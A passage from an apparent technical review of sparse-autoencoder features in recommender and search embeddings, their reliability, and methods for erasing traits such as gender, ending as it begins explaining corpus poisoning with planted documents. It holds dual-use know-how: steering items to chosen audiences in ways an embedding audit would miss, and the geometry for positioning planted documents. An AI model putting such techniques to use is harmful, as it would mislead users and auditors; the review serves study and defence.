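Each feature was scored by how many of the items that activated it most matched its name. With matrix factorisation on MovieLens-1M, all of the top 50 films for the comedy and horror features had the matching genre label, compared with about half for crime. One feature tracked popularity. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) uses features of this kind to control popularity bias.

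Their dictionaries were small, with 22 features for 20-dimensional film vectors and 70 for 100-dimensional music vectors. That leaves little or no room to give each of many overlapping concepts its own direction, so the embeddings may encode a trait even if no feature is named after it.

Arviv and colleagues also raised one feature in the vector for Bob Dylan, which moved him up the recommendations of people who mainly listened to metal, contemporary pop or electronic music. An operator could use this method to push an item to a chosen audience without changing any user's vector, so an audit of user embeddings alone would miss the change.

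In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to decompose a transformer's hidden state after each item in a person's history. For each film genre, they found the feature whose activation correlated most with whether the current film belonged to that genre. In GPTRec, a model that predicts the next item, the average correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best raw coordinates. Some of the gap is probably because the SAE had 2,048 features to choose from, while the hidden state had only 64 coordinates. Linear probes trained on genre labels reached 0.7.

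These scores measure how well a feature identifies the film someone has just watched, which may be weak evidence of their lasting tastes. The code is also less compact than "sparse" suggests. At the chosen setting, an average of 102 features were active at each step, more than the 64 numbers in the vector they were meant to explain.

Changing the features showed which names were reliable. Raising GPTRec's science-fiction feature steadily increased the share of science fiction in the recommendations. But when Klenitskiy and colleagues raised the BERT4Rec feature that best matched Westerns, the model recommended more war films and hardly any more Westerns. The feature's correlation with Westerns was only 0.16, so it was a poor match despite being the best available.

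In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) placed an SAE in the middle of each of two recommenders, ELSA and MultVAE, which compress a user's history into a vector and then expand it into a score for every item. With ELSA on a large film dataset, an SAE with 32 active features kept 95% of the original recall, or 97% when they trained it to preserve angles between vectors.

They scored the features using tags that viewers had given to films. For each tag, they measured how concentrated its activation was on a few features and how much that activation differed from the average tag's. Tags for people and characters, such as "quentin tarantino" and "james bond", had distinctive patterns, while "boring" didn't.

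They then tried to steer recommendations towards a tag by mixing its feature into the user's code:

z̃ = (1 − α) z̄ + α e_j

where z̄ is the user's code scaled to sum to 1, e_j has a 1 for feature j and zeros elsewhere, and α sets the strength. With ELSA, mild steering at α = 0.1 produced more films with the chosen tag while keeping the recommendations relevant. With MultVAE, steering failed completely when the team used the feature that best represented each tag, because many tags shared the same features. Yet MultVAE had the most narrowly concentrated tags. An operator who chose between the recommenders by that score alone would have picked the one that was harder to control.

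Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, come closest to examining a sensitive trait. They decomposed item embeddings from Amazon's fashion department into 50 features and had a language model name them. Six features responded mainly to women's products. Multiplying the activations of these six by 1.5 raised the share of women's products in 50 users' recommendations from 53% to 54%, and halving them lowered it to 52%.

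One percentage point is half an item in a list of 50. Alfasi and colleagues don't report changing six unrelated features for comparison, so the effect might not be specific to the six they chose. They also trained the SAE on item vectors but describe the change as applying to user representations, so it's unclear what they altered. A feature for women's clothing shows that the system distinguishes between products, but not that a user's vector reveals the user's gender.

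The two ways of judging features sometimes disagreed. One score measured how similar a feature's top items were in the recommender's vector space. The language model consistently linked one feature to women's clothing, but that feature had one of the lowest scores of all 50 because its items were scattered across that space.

| Study | What the SAE decomposed | How the researchers scored the features |
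|---|---|---|
| Kozaczuk and colleagues | Finished user embeddings | Recovery of known behaviours, searches for groups of people |
| Arviv and colleagues | User and item embeddings | Share of top items that match the feature's name |
| Klenitskiy and colleagues | Hidden state after each item | Correlation, AUC and sensitivity for genres |
| Spišák and colleagues | User vector inside the recommender | How narrowly tags map to features |
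| Alfasi and colleagues | Item embeddings | Similarity of top items, labels from a language model |

Only Kozaczuk and colleagues checked features against facts about people. The other scores are based on properties of items, such as genres and tags. These scores can show that a feature has a consistent meaning, but an auditor looking for age or health would still have to test the feature on users whose age or health is known.

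An operator can also train embeddings to be readable from the start. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, Vančura, Spišák and colleagues (2026) trained a version of ELSA whose item vectors gradually lose all but their largest entries. On a dataset of book ratings, with 1,024 bytes per item, its NDCG@100 was 0.491, compared with 0.436 for ordinary ELSA with an SAE added afterwards and 0.489 for full-size ELSA. The remaining entries sorted books into groups such as "Children's Classics", although Vančura and colleagues judged the groups only by inspecting examples. An auditor of a finished system can't use this method and has to add an SAE and accept some loss of accuracy.

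## How far the extracted features can be trusted

A readable list of features is weak evidence that the features are real. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) always produces a list of features, and a language model can usually name them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have obtained plausible names even for features extracted from language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

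Most research on this problem uses the vectors that language models compute at each token, not finished embeddings.

### Tests against random baselines

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first checked whether SAEs recover features that are known to exist. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each artificial vector by adding up about 20 of them. Some directions occurred up to 20,000 times as often as others, because real features vary widely in frequency. The SAEs also had 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, so their settings matched the data.

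The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance,

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average vector. All four SAE designs scored about 0.71. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, which Bouchacourt and Brison used on text embeddings, recovered 43%.

The recovered directions were mostly common ones, because leaving out a direction that occurs in one text in 10,000 barely changes the average error. An auditor looking for a rare trait could therefore miss it. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs still found almost none.

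Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that kept some parts random:

- **Frozen decoder:** each feature's direction stays at its random starting value, and training changes only which texts activate it.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** directions can move, but their cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
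- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that decide which texts activate a feature stay random, and training adjusts only the directions and activation thresholds.

If standard tests measure real learning, baseline versions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should do much worse than trained ones. On interpretability, they scored almost as well. In a naming test like the one O'Neill and colleagues used, a trained SAE reached an accuracy of 0.90 and a baseline reached 0.87, where guessing would score 0.5.

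The table shows other results for one design, BatchTopK, on vectors from Google's Gemma-2-2B. Sparse probing measures how accurately one or five features can detect a concept such as positive sentiment. Causal editing swaps feature values between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", then checks whether the model's answer for Paris's country changes to Japan while its answer for the language spoken there stays French.

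| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary says that the baselines "match" trained SAEs on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), but those two scores come from different baselines, and neither did well on both tests. In 30 comparisons, the trained SAE did significantly better on one-feature probing in 21 and on editing in 20. The remaining comparisons don't show that the versions were equal, because each version had only three training runs.

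The two decoder baselines are also less random than they sound. In both, training still determines which texts activate a feature, and the naming test depends on this. In the soft-frozen version, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept orthogonal to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so it could learn a weak version of a real concept. However, raising the minimum similarity to 0.95, which reduces that 0.6 to about 0.31, lowered the editing score only to 0.68 and the probing score only to 0.64.

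The result hardest to dismiss is that about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had naming scores above 0.7, even though its activation patterns are close to random. Some of the 73,728 features will match a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs. An auditor can learn little from a naming score without running the same test on a frozen version of the SAE.

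### Splitting and absorption

An SAE can split a real concept into several narrower features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one feature for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They detect splits by training a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count that feature as part of the same concept.

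Splitting can hide a trait from an auditor who compares two groups one feature at a time. Suppose a single dialect feature would be active in 60% of one group's queries and 20% of the other's. With 200 queries per group, that is 120 against 40, a difference the auditor would easily detect. If the SAE splits the dialect evenly into 20 features, one for each spelling or turn of phrase, each might be active in six queries against two. Chance could easily produce that difference, and none of the 20 would remain significant after correcting for testing thousands of features. Adding up related features before comparing the groups would recover the difference, but the auditor first has to recognise that they are related.

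Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with "s" but did not activate on "short". A separate feature for "short" activated instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with s" direction. When they removed that component, switching off the "short" feature no longer had much effect on the model's ability to spell the word's first letter.

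A hypothetical medical search engine shows why training encourages this. Let w₁ be the direction for "female patient" and w₂ the direction for "pregnancy", both of length 1 and at right angles. A query about pregnancy has the embedding w₁ + w₂. The SAE can reconstruct it in two ways:

w₁ + w₂ = 1 · w₁ + 1 · w₂ = √2 · [(w₁ + w₂)/√2]

An SAE can represent a query about pregnancy with two features, "female patient" and "pregnancy", whose activations total 2, or with a single "pregnancy" feature that also encodes female gender and has an activation of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the single feature incurs a smaller penalty in an SAE that penalises total activation, and it leaves a TopK SAE with a slot for another feature. The "female patient" feature then activates for most queries about women but not for those about pregnancy. An auditor who relied on it would miss gender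 in the queries where it is most obvious, and would attribute gender's effect on the ranking to "pregnancy". *Tree SAE* (2026) gives a similar example of a feature for female names that activates on all of them except "Lily".

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in SAEs that have more features or fewer active at once. The true rates are probably higher, because the test counts only cases where the main features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes over.

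To reduce the problem, *Tree SAE* arranges features in a hierarchy, and *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty for spreading one concept over redundant features. For an existing SAE, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) advises checking how many true cases a feature catches. This check needs labelled texts, so an auditor can run it for gender but not for a trait nobody has thought of.

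### Different features from one run to the next

The features an SAE finds depend partly on the random weights it starts training from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random start. Only 30% of the features were shared. An auditor might therefore find a feature for religious vocabulary in one run and none in the next, and an auditor who trained only once wouldn't know whether to trust the result. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the vectors, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

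Agreement between training runs depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) varied the number of active features per token, training three TopK SAEs at each of three settings on a small language model, Pythia-70m. They called a feature stable if both other runs had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. With 64 active features per token, 64% of features were stable, compared with 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. At 256, most features rarely or never activated, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. Pythia-70m's vectors have only 512 numbers, so 256 active features is an extreme setting.

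Lim and colleagues could also predict a feature's stability from a single run, with an AUC of 0.87. The best predictor was how close the feature's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Isolated features were less stable, although the researchers had expected them to be more stable. An auditor with time for only one run could use this measure to decide which features to distrust, but the researchers did not test it on embeddings.

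Gerasimov and colleagues partly defend SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 vectors and found that most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The unstable features mattered little individually, since removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. As a group, they covered much the same region of the vector space in every run, but the runs divided that region into features differently.

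This is only mildly reassuring if the trait is dialect. The unstable features were rarer and responded more to word fragments, capitalisation and punctuation. "Substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. Dialect shows in writing partly through unusual spellings, so dialect features may be among the least repeatable.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from features that recurred across runs, with almost no loss of explained variance. An auditor could do the same to get a more stable list of features. But a feature that appeared in only one run might be the only sign of a rare trait, so the discarded features are worth checking too.

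More training data also helps. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired features one to one, first by what activates them (the encoder) and then by their directions (the decoder). They counted a match as strict only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7.

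| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

These figures are for Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, and probing and naming scores didn't rise consistently with more data. An SAE can therefore pass the usual tests even though most of its features would change if it were trained on more data.

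Partner features can also differ in meaning. In one pair, the feature from the SAE trained on 5 million tokens responded to medical topics, especially cancer, while its partner in the reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code. An auditor checking for health information could find a medical feature in one SAE but not in the other.

The match rates may even overstate how reproducible the features are. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give have the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that both SAEs began training from the same random weights. SAEs with different starting weights would probably agree less.

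### When the attribute is known in advance

If an auditor has labels for a trait, an ordinary probe is usually a better tool than SAE features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, using the vector that Gemma-2-9B computes at a text's last token. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the classes. The ordinary probes used the original vector, with logistic regression, decision trees, a small neural network and two other methods.

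The researchers asked whether adding the SAE would help someone who already had the ordinary methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAEs also didn't help on average when data was scarce, even with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data, both of which auditors looking for rare traits often face.

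SAE probes also generalized worse when the text changed. A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't activate on the French phrase at all. A feature that reliably detects mentions of an illness in standard English might likewise fail on another language or dialect, and an auditor could mistake that failure for the absence of the trait.

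Newer work has not closed the gap between SAEs and linear probes. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested a newer design on the same 113 datasets and found only a marginal improvement over older SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial data whose true features are known, so faulty labels can't explain the gap there. Linear probes averaged an F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Outside language, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model with sparse autoencoders* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted the size of a physics model's errors with an AUC of 0.925, but no single SAE feature passed the tests for that property.

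These results are unsurprising. An SAE computes its code from the vector, so the code can't contain more information about the trait than the vector does, and with a reconstruction error of 15% or more, the code could easily lose the trait. A probe is trained directly on labels for the trait.

### Searching for unknown attributes

None of these comparisons tests the use that *Position* recommends for SAEs, which is finding concepts that nobody specified beforehand. Its examples include finding which themes make people click on a headline and which distinguish the speeches of two political parties.

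Two findings by Kantamneni and colleagues partly support this view. In a dataset meant to separate human writing from ChatGPT's, they found that one of the most useful features responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could score well without learning anything about style. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature led them to mislabelled examples. A vote among three language models later differed from 25% of the labels.

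In both cases, they then showed that an ordinary classifier could have revealed the same problem if they had looked at which texts it scored highest. The SAE wasn't strictly necessary, but it prompted them to look. An SAE can also separate several causes that a single classifier would blend into one score. On the mislabelled sentences, the grammar feature was more accurate than a classifier trained on the faulty labels, so such features could be useful when trait labels come from an unreliable survey.

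Doubts about SAEs matter less in an audit, as long as auditors treat features as leads and check them with paired queries on the original retriever. A gap between the paired results is real even if the feature is unstable or badly named. But failing to find a feature for a trait is only weak evidence that the embeddings don't encode it, because the SAE may have missed, split or absorbed the trait. Someone can also tamper with an SAE or manipulate its input to mislead an auditor. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) reports that replacing one word with a synonym can change many of a text's strongest features.

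### How much applies to embeddings

The argument about absorption should apply well to text embeddings, because it requires only a sparse code and one concept that always comes with another. Text embeddings appear to have that structure, since O'Neill and colleagues found families of general and specific features in them. The exact absorption rates probably won't carry over, because Chanin and colleagues measured them on first letters, which matter much less for search than for spelling.

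The comparison with probes is also fairly close to an audit of embeddings, because it used one vector per text, taken from the last position, as some encoders do. But Gemma-2-9B was trained to predict the next word, while an encoder is trained to put information about the whole text into that one vector, so the size of the gap could differ for an encoder.

Instability could be worse for embeddings because an encoder supplies one vector per document, while a language model supplies one per token, so there is less data to train on. Bouchacourt and Brison trained on about 246,000 vectors, a twentieth of the smallest amount that Ghosh and colleagues tried. But Bouchacourt and Brison's SAEs also had fewer features to learn, which should reduce instability, so the match rates for language models are only a rough guide to embeddings.

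Evidence from user embeddings is more encouraging. Kozaczuk and colleagues recovered 73 of 75 known behaviours, and their near-random baseline performed about as well as the trained SAE only on short vectors. But they tested 75 behaviours in 256 dimensions, whereas Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. Real embeddings may hold far more concepts than the 75 in the first test, and nobody knows whether they hold as many per dimension as the second.

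An auditor can settle some of this by running tests on the embeddings being audited. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE on 500 million vectors, so several runs and a few frozen baselines on a few million embeddings should be practical. It would also help to test whether an SAE search that doesn't use labels finds a trait the auditor already has labels for. If that trait is about as common as the ones the auditor is worried about, missing it would show that a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that those traits are absent.

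## Removing a sensitive attribute from embeddings

When embeddings reveal gender, the operator can try to remove that information from the vectors and keep the rest. Removal can also serve as a test, because if deleting a trait leaves the recommendations unchanged, the system probably wasn't using it.

In the two-coordinate example, removing dialect means setting the second coordinate of every query to zero. The patient's question and the same question in the other dialect then both become (1, 0) after rescaling to length 1. This vector has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with documents A and B and 0.80 with C. Document C ranked second for the first patient and now ranks last, so dialect affected the order.

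With real embeddings, the test can mislead. Recommendations may change because the removal damaged something else, so the auditor should also delete something unrelated of similar size for comparison. They may stay the same because the removal missed part of the trait. The auditor has to compare the lists directly, since two different lists can be equally accurate. The distance the vectors moved is a poor guide to how much the lists changed. Chen and colleagues added random noise to user embeddings 300 times and found a correlation of only −0.26 between the squared distance moved and the similarity of the top-ten lists.

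### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training removes a trait while the recommender is still learning. An attacker model learns to predict the trait from the current user embeddings, then the recommender adjusts those embeddings to make the attacker fail, and the two keep alternating. The recommender typically minimises

L = L_rec − λ L_attack

where L_rec is its own prediction error, L_attack is the attacker's error, and a larger λ gives more weight to privacy.

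Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021) object in *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks* that training against one fixed attacker doesn't guarantee protection against others. Chen and colleagues tested this on MovieLens-1M with a recommender trained to resist a neural network attacker. They concluded that it protected users less well against other kinds of classifier, because those classifiers' attack scores fell by a smaller percentage. But most of them had scored lower than the neural network before this training. Afterward, balanced accuracy for gender was between 0.54 and 0.56 for the neural network and all eight alternatives. The experiment therefore doesn't demonstrate the problem, although the objection is sound in principle.

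Zhang and colleagues instead propose differential privacy, adding noise to users' features and to the training loss so that protection doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's method. But noise can greatly reduce ranking quality. A different noise method that Yu and colleagues tested cut NDCG@10 by 48% on average and still hid traits less well than the three alternatives.

### Making groups indistinguishable after training

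Post-training unlearning leaves the finished recommender alone and edits only the user embeddings. It minimises

L = ℓ_u + α ℓ_r

where ℓ_u measures how easily the groups can be told apart, ℓ_r penalises damage to the recommendations, and α balances the two.

One version of ℓ_u, the user-to-user loss, pulls individual users of different genders towards each other. Another, the distribution-to-distribution loss, compares whole groups using the maximum mean discrepancy:

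MMD² = (average κ within group 1) + (average κ within group 2) − 2 × (average κ between groups)

Here κ is a similarity score that is near 1 for two close vectors and near 0 for two distant ones. If both groups' embeddings are distributed the same way, users are as similar to the other group as to their own, and the loss is zero. For traits with many values, Chen and colleagues compare each group with the whole population instead of with every other group.

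Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reran both methods in *Reproducibility Companion Paper*. The table shows their results for gender on MovieLens-1M with neural matrix factorisation. "Retraining" means training the recommender from scratch with the distribution loss included.

| Method | Attack AUC, neural network | Attack AUC, boosted trees | NDCG@10 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
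| No removal | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.424 | – |
| User-to-user | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.367 | 257 |
| Distribution-to-distribution | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.411 | 27 |
| Retraining | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.425 | 3,692 |
| Adversarial training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.425 | 6,599 |

As in the original tests, the user-to-user method made the sensitive attribute easier for boosted trees to predict. Their AUC after removal was between 0.88 and 1.00 across all six combinations of dataset and recommender. The paper aims to validate the methods and doesn't discuss these scores.

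An edit that depends only on a user's embedding can't add information about gender. But the user-to-user method uses each person's gender to decide where to move their vector, and here it almost certainly encoded that gender in the vector. Someone who stole the protected embeddings would learn more about users' gender than they would from the originals.

An attack AUC well below 0.5 isn't evidence of extra privacy, although Li and colleagues treat lower scores as better. An attacker with an AUC of 0.39 against the distribution method could reverse every prediction and get 0.61. The low score may be an artefact of equalising the groups before splitting users into training and test sets. If the women's embeddings are slightly to one side of the men's in the training set, they must be slightly to the other side in the test set, so the attacker learns the wrong direction.

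Results also varied between recommenders and datasets. With LightGCN on MovieLens-1M, the neural attacker still inferred the attribute correctly for 66% of users after distribution-based removal, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported a balanced accuracy of 0.51 for the same type of loss. On the smaller MovieLens-100K, adversarial training of the matrix factorisation model raised the neural attacker's AUC from 0.73 to 0.77.

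The main advantage of editing embeddings after training is speed. With LightGCN on the music dataset LFM-2B, the distribution method took 49 seconds, compared with about 40 hours for retraining and 53 hours for adversarial training.

To protect recommendation quality, Chen and colleagues later changed ℓ_r to preserve the order of each user's original top 20 items. This cut the average loss of NDCG from 4.9% to 1.9%. It also made the method useless for testing whether a recommender relied on gender, because the training is designed to keep the lists the same whether or not it did. Any differences the lists already had are preserved too, so lower probe scores need not mean fairer lists.

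### Removing several attributes at once

Operators may need to hide several traits, and removing one barely hides the others. When Yu and colleagues removed occupation from LightGCN embeddings, the balanced accuracy of predicting gender fell only from 0.713 to 0.707.

Their method, *LEGO*, has two steps. It first makes a separate copy of the user embeddings for each trait. A small neural network learns to predict the trait from the copy, and the method moves the vectors to reduce the estimated mutual information

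Î = average of [log q(aᵢ | uᵢ) − average over j of log q(aⱼ | uᵢ)]

where q is the network's predicted probability, uᵢ is user i's vector and aᵢ is that user's trait. The estimate is high when the network gives users' true labels much more probability than labels drawn from other users. A limit on how far the vectors can move protects the recommendations.

The second step averages the copies, with weights chosen to minimise the total estimated information about all the traits. If the requirements change, the operator can reuse existing copies and recalculate only the weights. Removing several traits therefore takes nearly the same time as removing one.

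The next table shows the attacker's balanced accuracy before and after removal on MovieLens-1M, averaged over the removed traits. The "guessing" column shows the accuracy expected from random guessing, given two genders, three age bands and 21 occupations.

| Traits removed | Guessing | Neural collaborative filtering | LightGCN | MultVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.76 → 0.47 | 0.71 → 0.51 | 0.72 → 0.53 |
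| Gender and age | 0.42 | 0.72 → 0.56 | 0.67 → 0.51 | 0.68 → 0.53 |
| Gender, age and occupation | 0.29 | 0.51 → 0.42 | 0.48 → 0.39 | 0.49 → 0.40 |

LEGO removes gender almost completely when gender is the only trait it targets. When it targets all three traits, just over half of the attacker's advantage over guessing remains. This is likely in part because the copy without age information still contains gender, so averaging it with the copy without gender puts some gender information back. LEGO did better on MovieLens-100K, where at most 22% of the advantage remained when it targeted three traits.

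Across all tests, LEGO cut balanced accuracy by 24% and NDCG@10 by 3.4% on average, while adversarial training cut them by 18% and 30%. Adversarial training beat LEGO in some cases. With neural collaborative filtering on MovieLens-1M, it left less information about gender and age than LEGO did (0.47 against 0.56) without lowering NDCG@10, although its attack scores varied more between runs.

Yu and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse their two-step method, LEGO, can be than removing all the traits jointly. This limit doesn't guarantee privacy, because joint removal can also leak the traits. They tested LEGO only against a neural network attacker. Because LEGO uses people's labels to edit their vectors, as the user-to-user method does, an auditor should repeat the test with boosted trees.

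### Linear erasure and its guarantee

*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method that comes with a mathematical guarantee and needs no repeated training. For an embedding x, the edited vector is

r(x) = x − Σ^{1/2} P (Σ^{1/2})⁺ (x − μ)

where μ is the average embedding, Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. Reading from the right, the formula subtracts the average and rescales the vector so that all directions vary equally. P then picks out the part that lies along the difference between the groups' averages. The formula converts this part back to the original scale and subtracts it from x. For a trait with two values, it removes at most one direction.

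After LEACE removes a binary sensitive attribute from embeddings, both groups have the same average embedding. No linear classifier can then predict the attribute with lower expected loss than one that gives everyone the same probability. Among affine edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the embeddings least, measured by average squared distance.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even for linear scores, equal group averages don't guarantee an AUC of 0.5. Suppose that along some direction every man scores 0, three-quarters of women score 1 and the other quarter score −3. Both averages are 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove. Yet a random woman outscores a random man 75% of the time, giving an AUC of 0.75. A decision tree could separate the two groups perfectly by checking whether the score is 0.

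A trait can also remain detectable within subgroups. Suppose female nurses and male engineers score 1, while male nurses and female engineers score −1. If the four groups are the same size, men and women have the same average score, but anyone who knows a person's occupation can tell their gender from the score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes removing a trait across the whole population from removing it within each category of a task.

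LEACE needs labels only to learn the formula, which then applies to everyone. The edit can't write a person's label into their vector, as the user-to-user method apparently did. *LEACE* also describes an "oracle" version that makes smaller changes by using each person's label z:

x′ = x − Σ_xz Σ_zz⁺ (z − E[z])

where Σ_xz is the covariance between embeddings and labels. With two groups, this shifts each group's average to the overall average. Because the shift depends on the label, the risk of adding information returns.

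A related method, RLACE, is a linear form of adversarial training. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a contest between a linear predictor and an edit that may remove only a limited number of directions.

### Switching off named features

An operator can also set unwanted SAE features to zero before reconstructing an embedding. Popularity bias is the best-measured use of feature editing in recommenders. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, trained an SAE on user vectors from SASRec. They then created artificial users who had chosen only popular or only unpopular items and scored each feature by

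d = (mean for popular − mean for unpopular) / √((σ²_popular + σ²_unpopular)/2)

They lowered features with a positive d and raised those with a negative one, making larger changes where d was further from zero.

The study measured exposure with the Gini index, which is 0 when the system recommends every item equally often. On MovieLens-1M, its strongest reported edit lowered the index from 0.749 to 0.668 and NDCG@10 from 0.117 to 0.111. Adding random noise to the features reduced accuracy by about as much but lowered the index only to 0.739.

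The follow-up, *From Insight to Intervention*, added a control that made the same changes to randomly chosen features. On MovieLens-1M, the Gini index was about 0.66 with the popularity features and 0.74 with random ones, so the choice of features mattered. The evidence was weaker on Yelp restaurant reviews, where the usual gap was about 0.01 and random features did slightly better in one setting. Both papers measured item exposure, but neither tested whether the edited vectors still revealed a user's taste for popular items.

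*LANGSAE EDITING* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) removes language identity from text embeddings. Multilingual encoders tend to place texts in the same language close together, so a Chinese query can return irrelevant Chinese passages ahead of relevant English ones. The method finds SAE features active in at least 99.9% of texts in a language and switches them off in both queries and documents.

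On Belebele, a benchmark with the same passages in ten languages, average NDCG@20 rose from 0.536 to 0.653. Passing the vectors through the SAE without switching anything off gave 0.541. The improvement was largest for Chinese queries, from 0.340 to 0.695, and negligible for Russian ones, from 0.274 to 0.277. Among the irrelevant results for Chinese queries, the share in Chinese fell from 98% to 40%. An even spread over the ten languages would be about 10%, so the results still strongly favored Chinese.

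Editing took 0.04 milliseconds per vector, about one-eighteenth of the time needed to encode the text again. It works on stored vectors without the original documents, but requires a language label for each vector. An operator with those labels could also subtract each language's average embedding, much as oracle LEACE does. The main comparison doesn't include that simpler method, so it's unclear how much of the gain required an SAE. Kim and colleagues also judged the remaining language signal from two-dimensional maps, so a classifier might still detect it.

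No published study appears to have switched off gender or age features in user embeddings and then checked whether a new classifier could still predict the trait. The closest test is the fashion experiment by Alfasi and colleagues, which scaled six features for women's products. Halving them kept about 97% of each user's top 50 recommendations in the list and moved those items by about one place. Bras, lingerie and flats became less common, while jeans and athletic wear became more common. This suggests the features track types of clothing more than the user's gender. *From Insight to Intervention* proposes, as future work, using artificial users to find gender features too.

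### Testing again after removal

The original probe can't show whether a removal worked, because the edit may simply have moved the trait somewhere that probe doesn't look. An auditor could re-test as follows:

1. Train new classifiers on the edited vectors, including linear probes, neural networks, nearest-neighbour methods and boosted trees.
2. Compare each score with guessing and with the score before removal. Investigate results well below chance as well as those above it.
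3. Repeat the test within subgroups, such as people in the same occupation.
4. For methods that use labels to edit vectors, check whether any classifier does better than it did on the originals.
5. Try to predict the trait from the recommendations.

The last test can expose a leak that every probe of the vectors missed. If a system computes its lists only from the user's vector and fixed item vectors, and gender can be predicted from the lists, then the user's vector still encodes gender. The auditor should use unfiltered lists, because leaving out items a user has already seen can itself reveal gender.

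One difficulty with this test is that any particular film appears in few people's lists. Vassøy and colleagues address this by first training item embeddings to predict which films the same people like, so the classifier can apply what it learns about one film to similar ones.

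## How planted documents and altered models manipulate retrieval

An operator who chooses an encoder carefully and removes sensitive attributes from its vectors can still lose control of the ranking. Strangers write many of the web pages, forum posts and product listings in a corpus, so an attacker can plant documents that surface for chosen queries, which is called corpus poisoning. An attacker can also manipulate the ranking by tampering with the encoder before the operator installs it, even if every document in the corpus is genuine.

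### What a planted document has to achieve

To appear in the top k results for a query, a planted document's vector has to be closer to the query than the kth-best genuine document is. If the attacker wants the document to appear for many queries, one position has to suit them all. For queries q₁ to qₙ and a planted vector p, the average dot product is

(1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ · p = q̄ · p

where q̄ is the average of the query vectors. If all the vectors have length 1, the best p points in the same direction as q̄, and its average cosine similarity with the queries is ‖q̄‖. That length depends on how alike the queries are:

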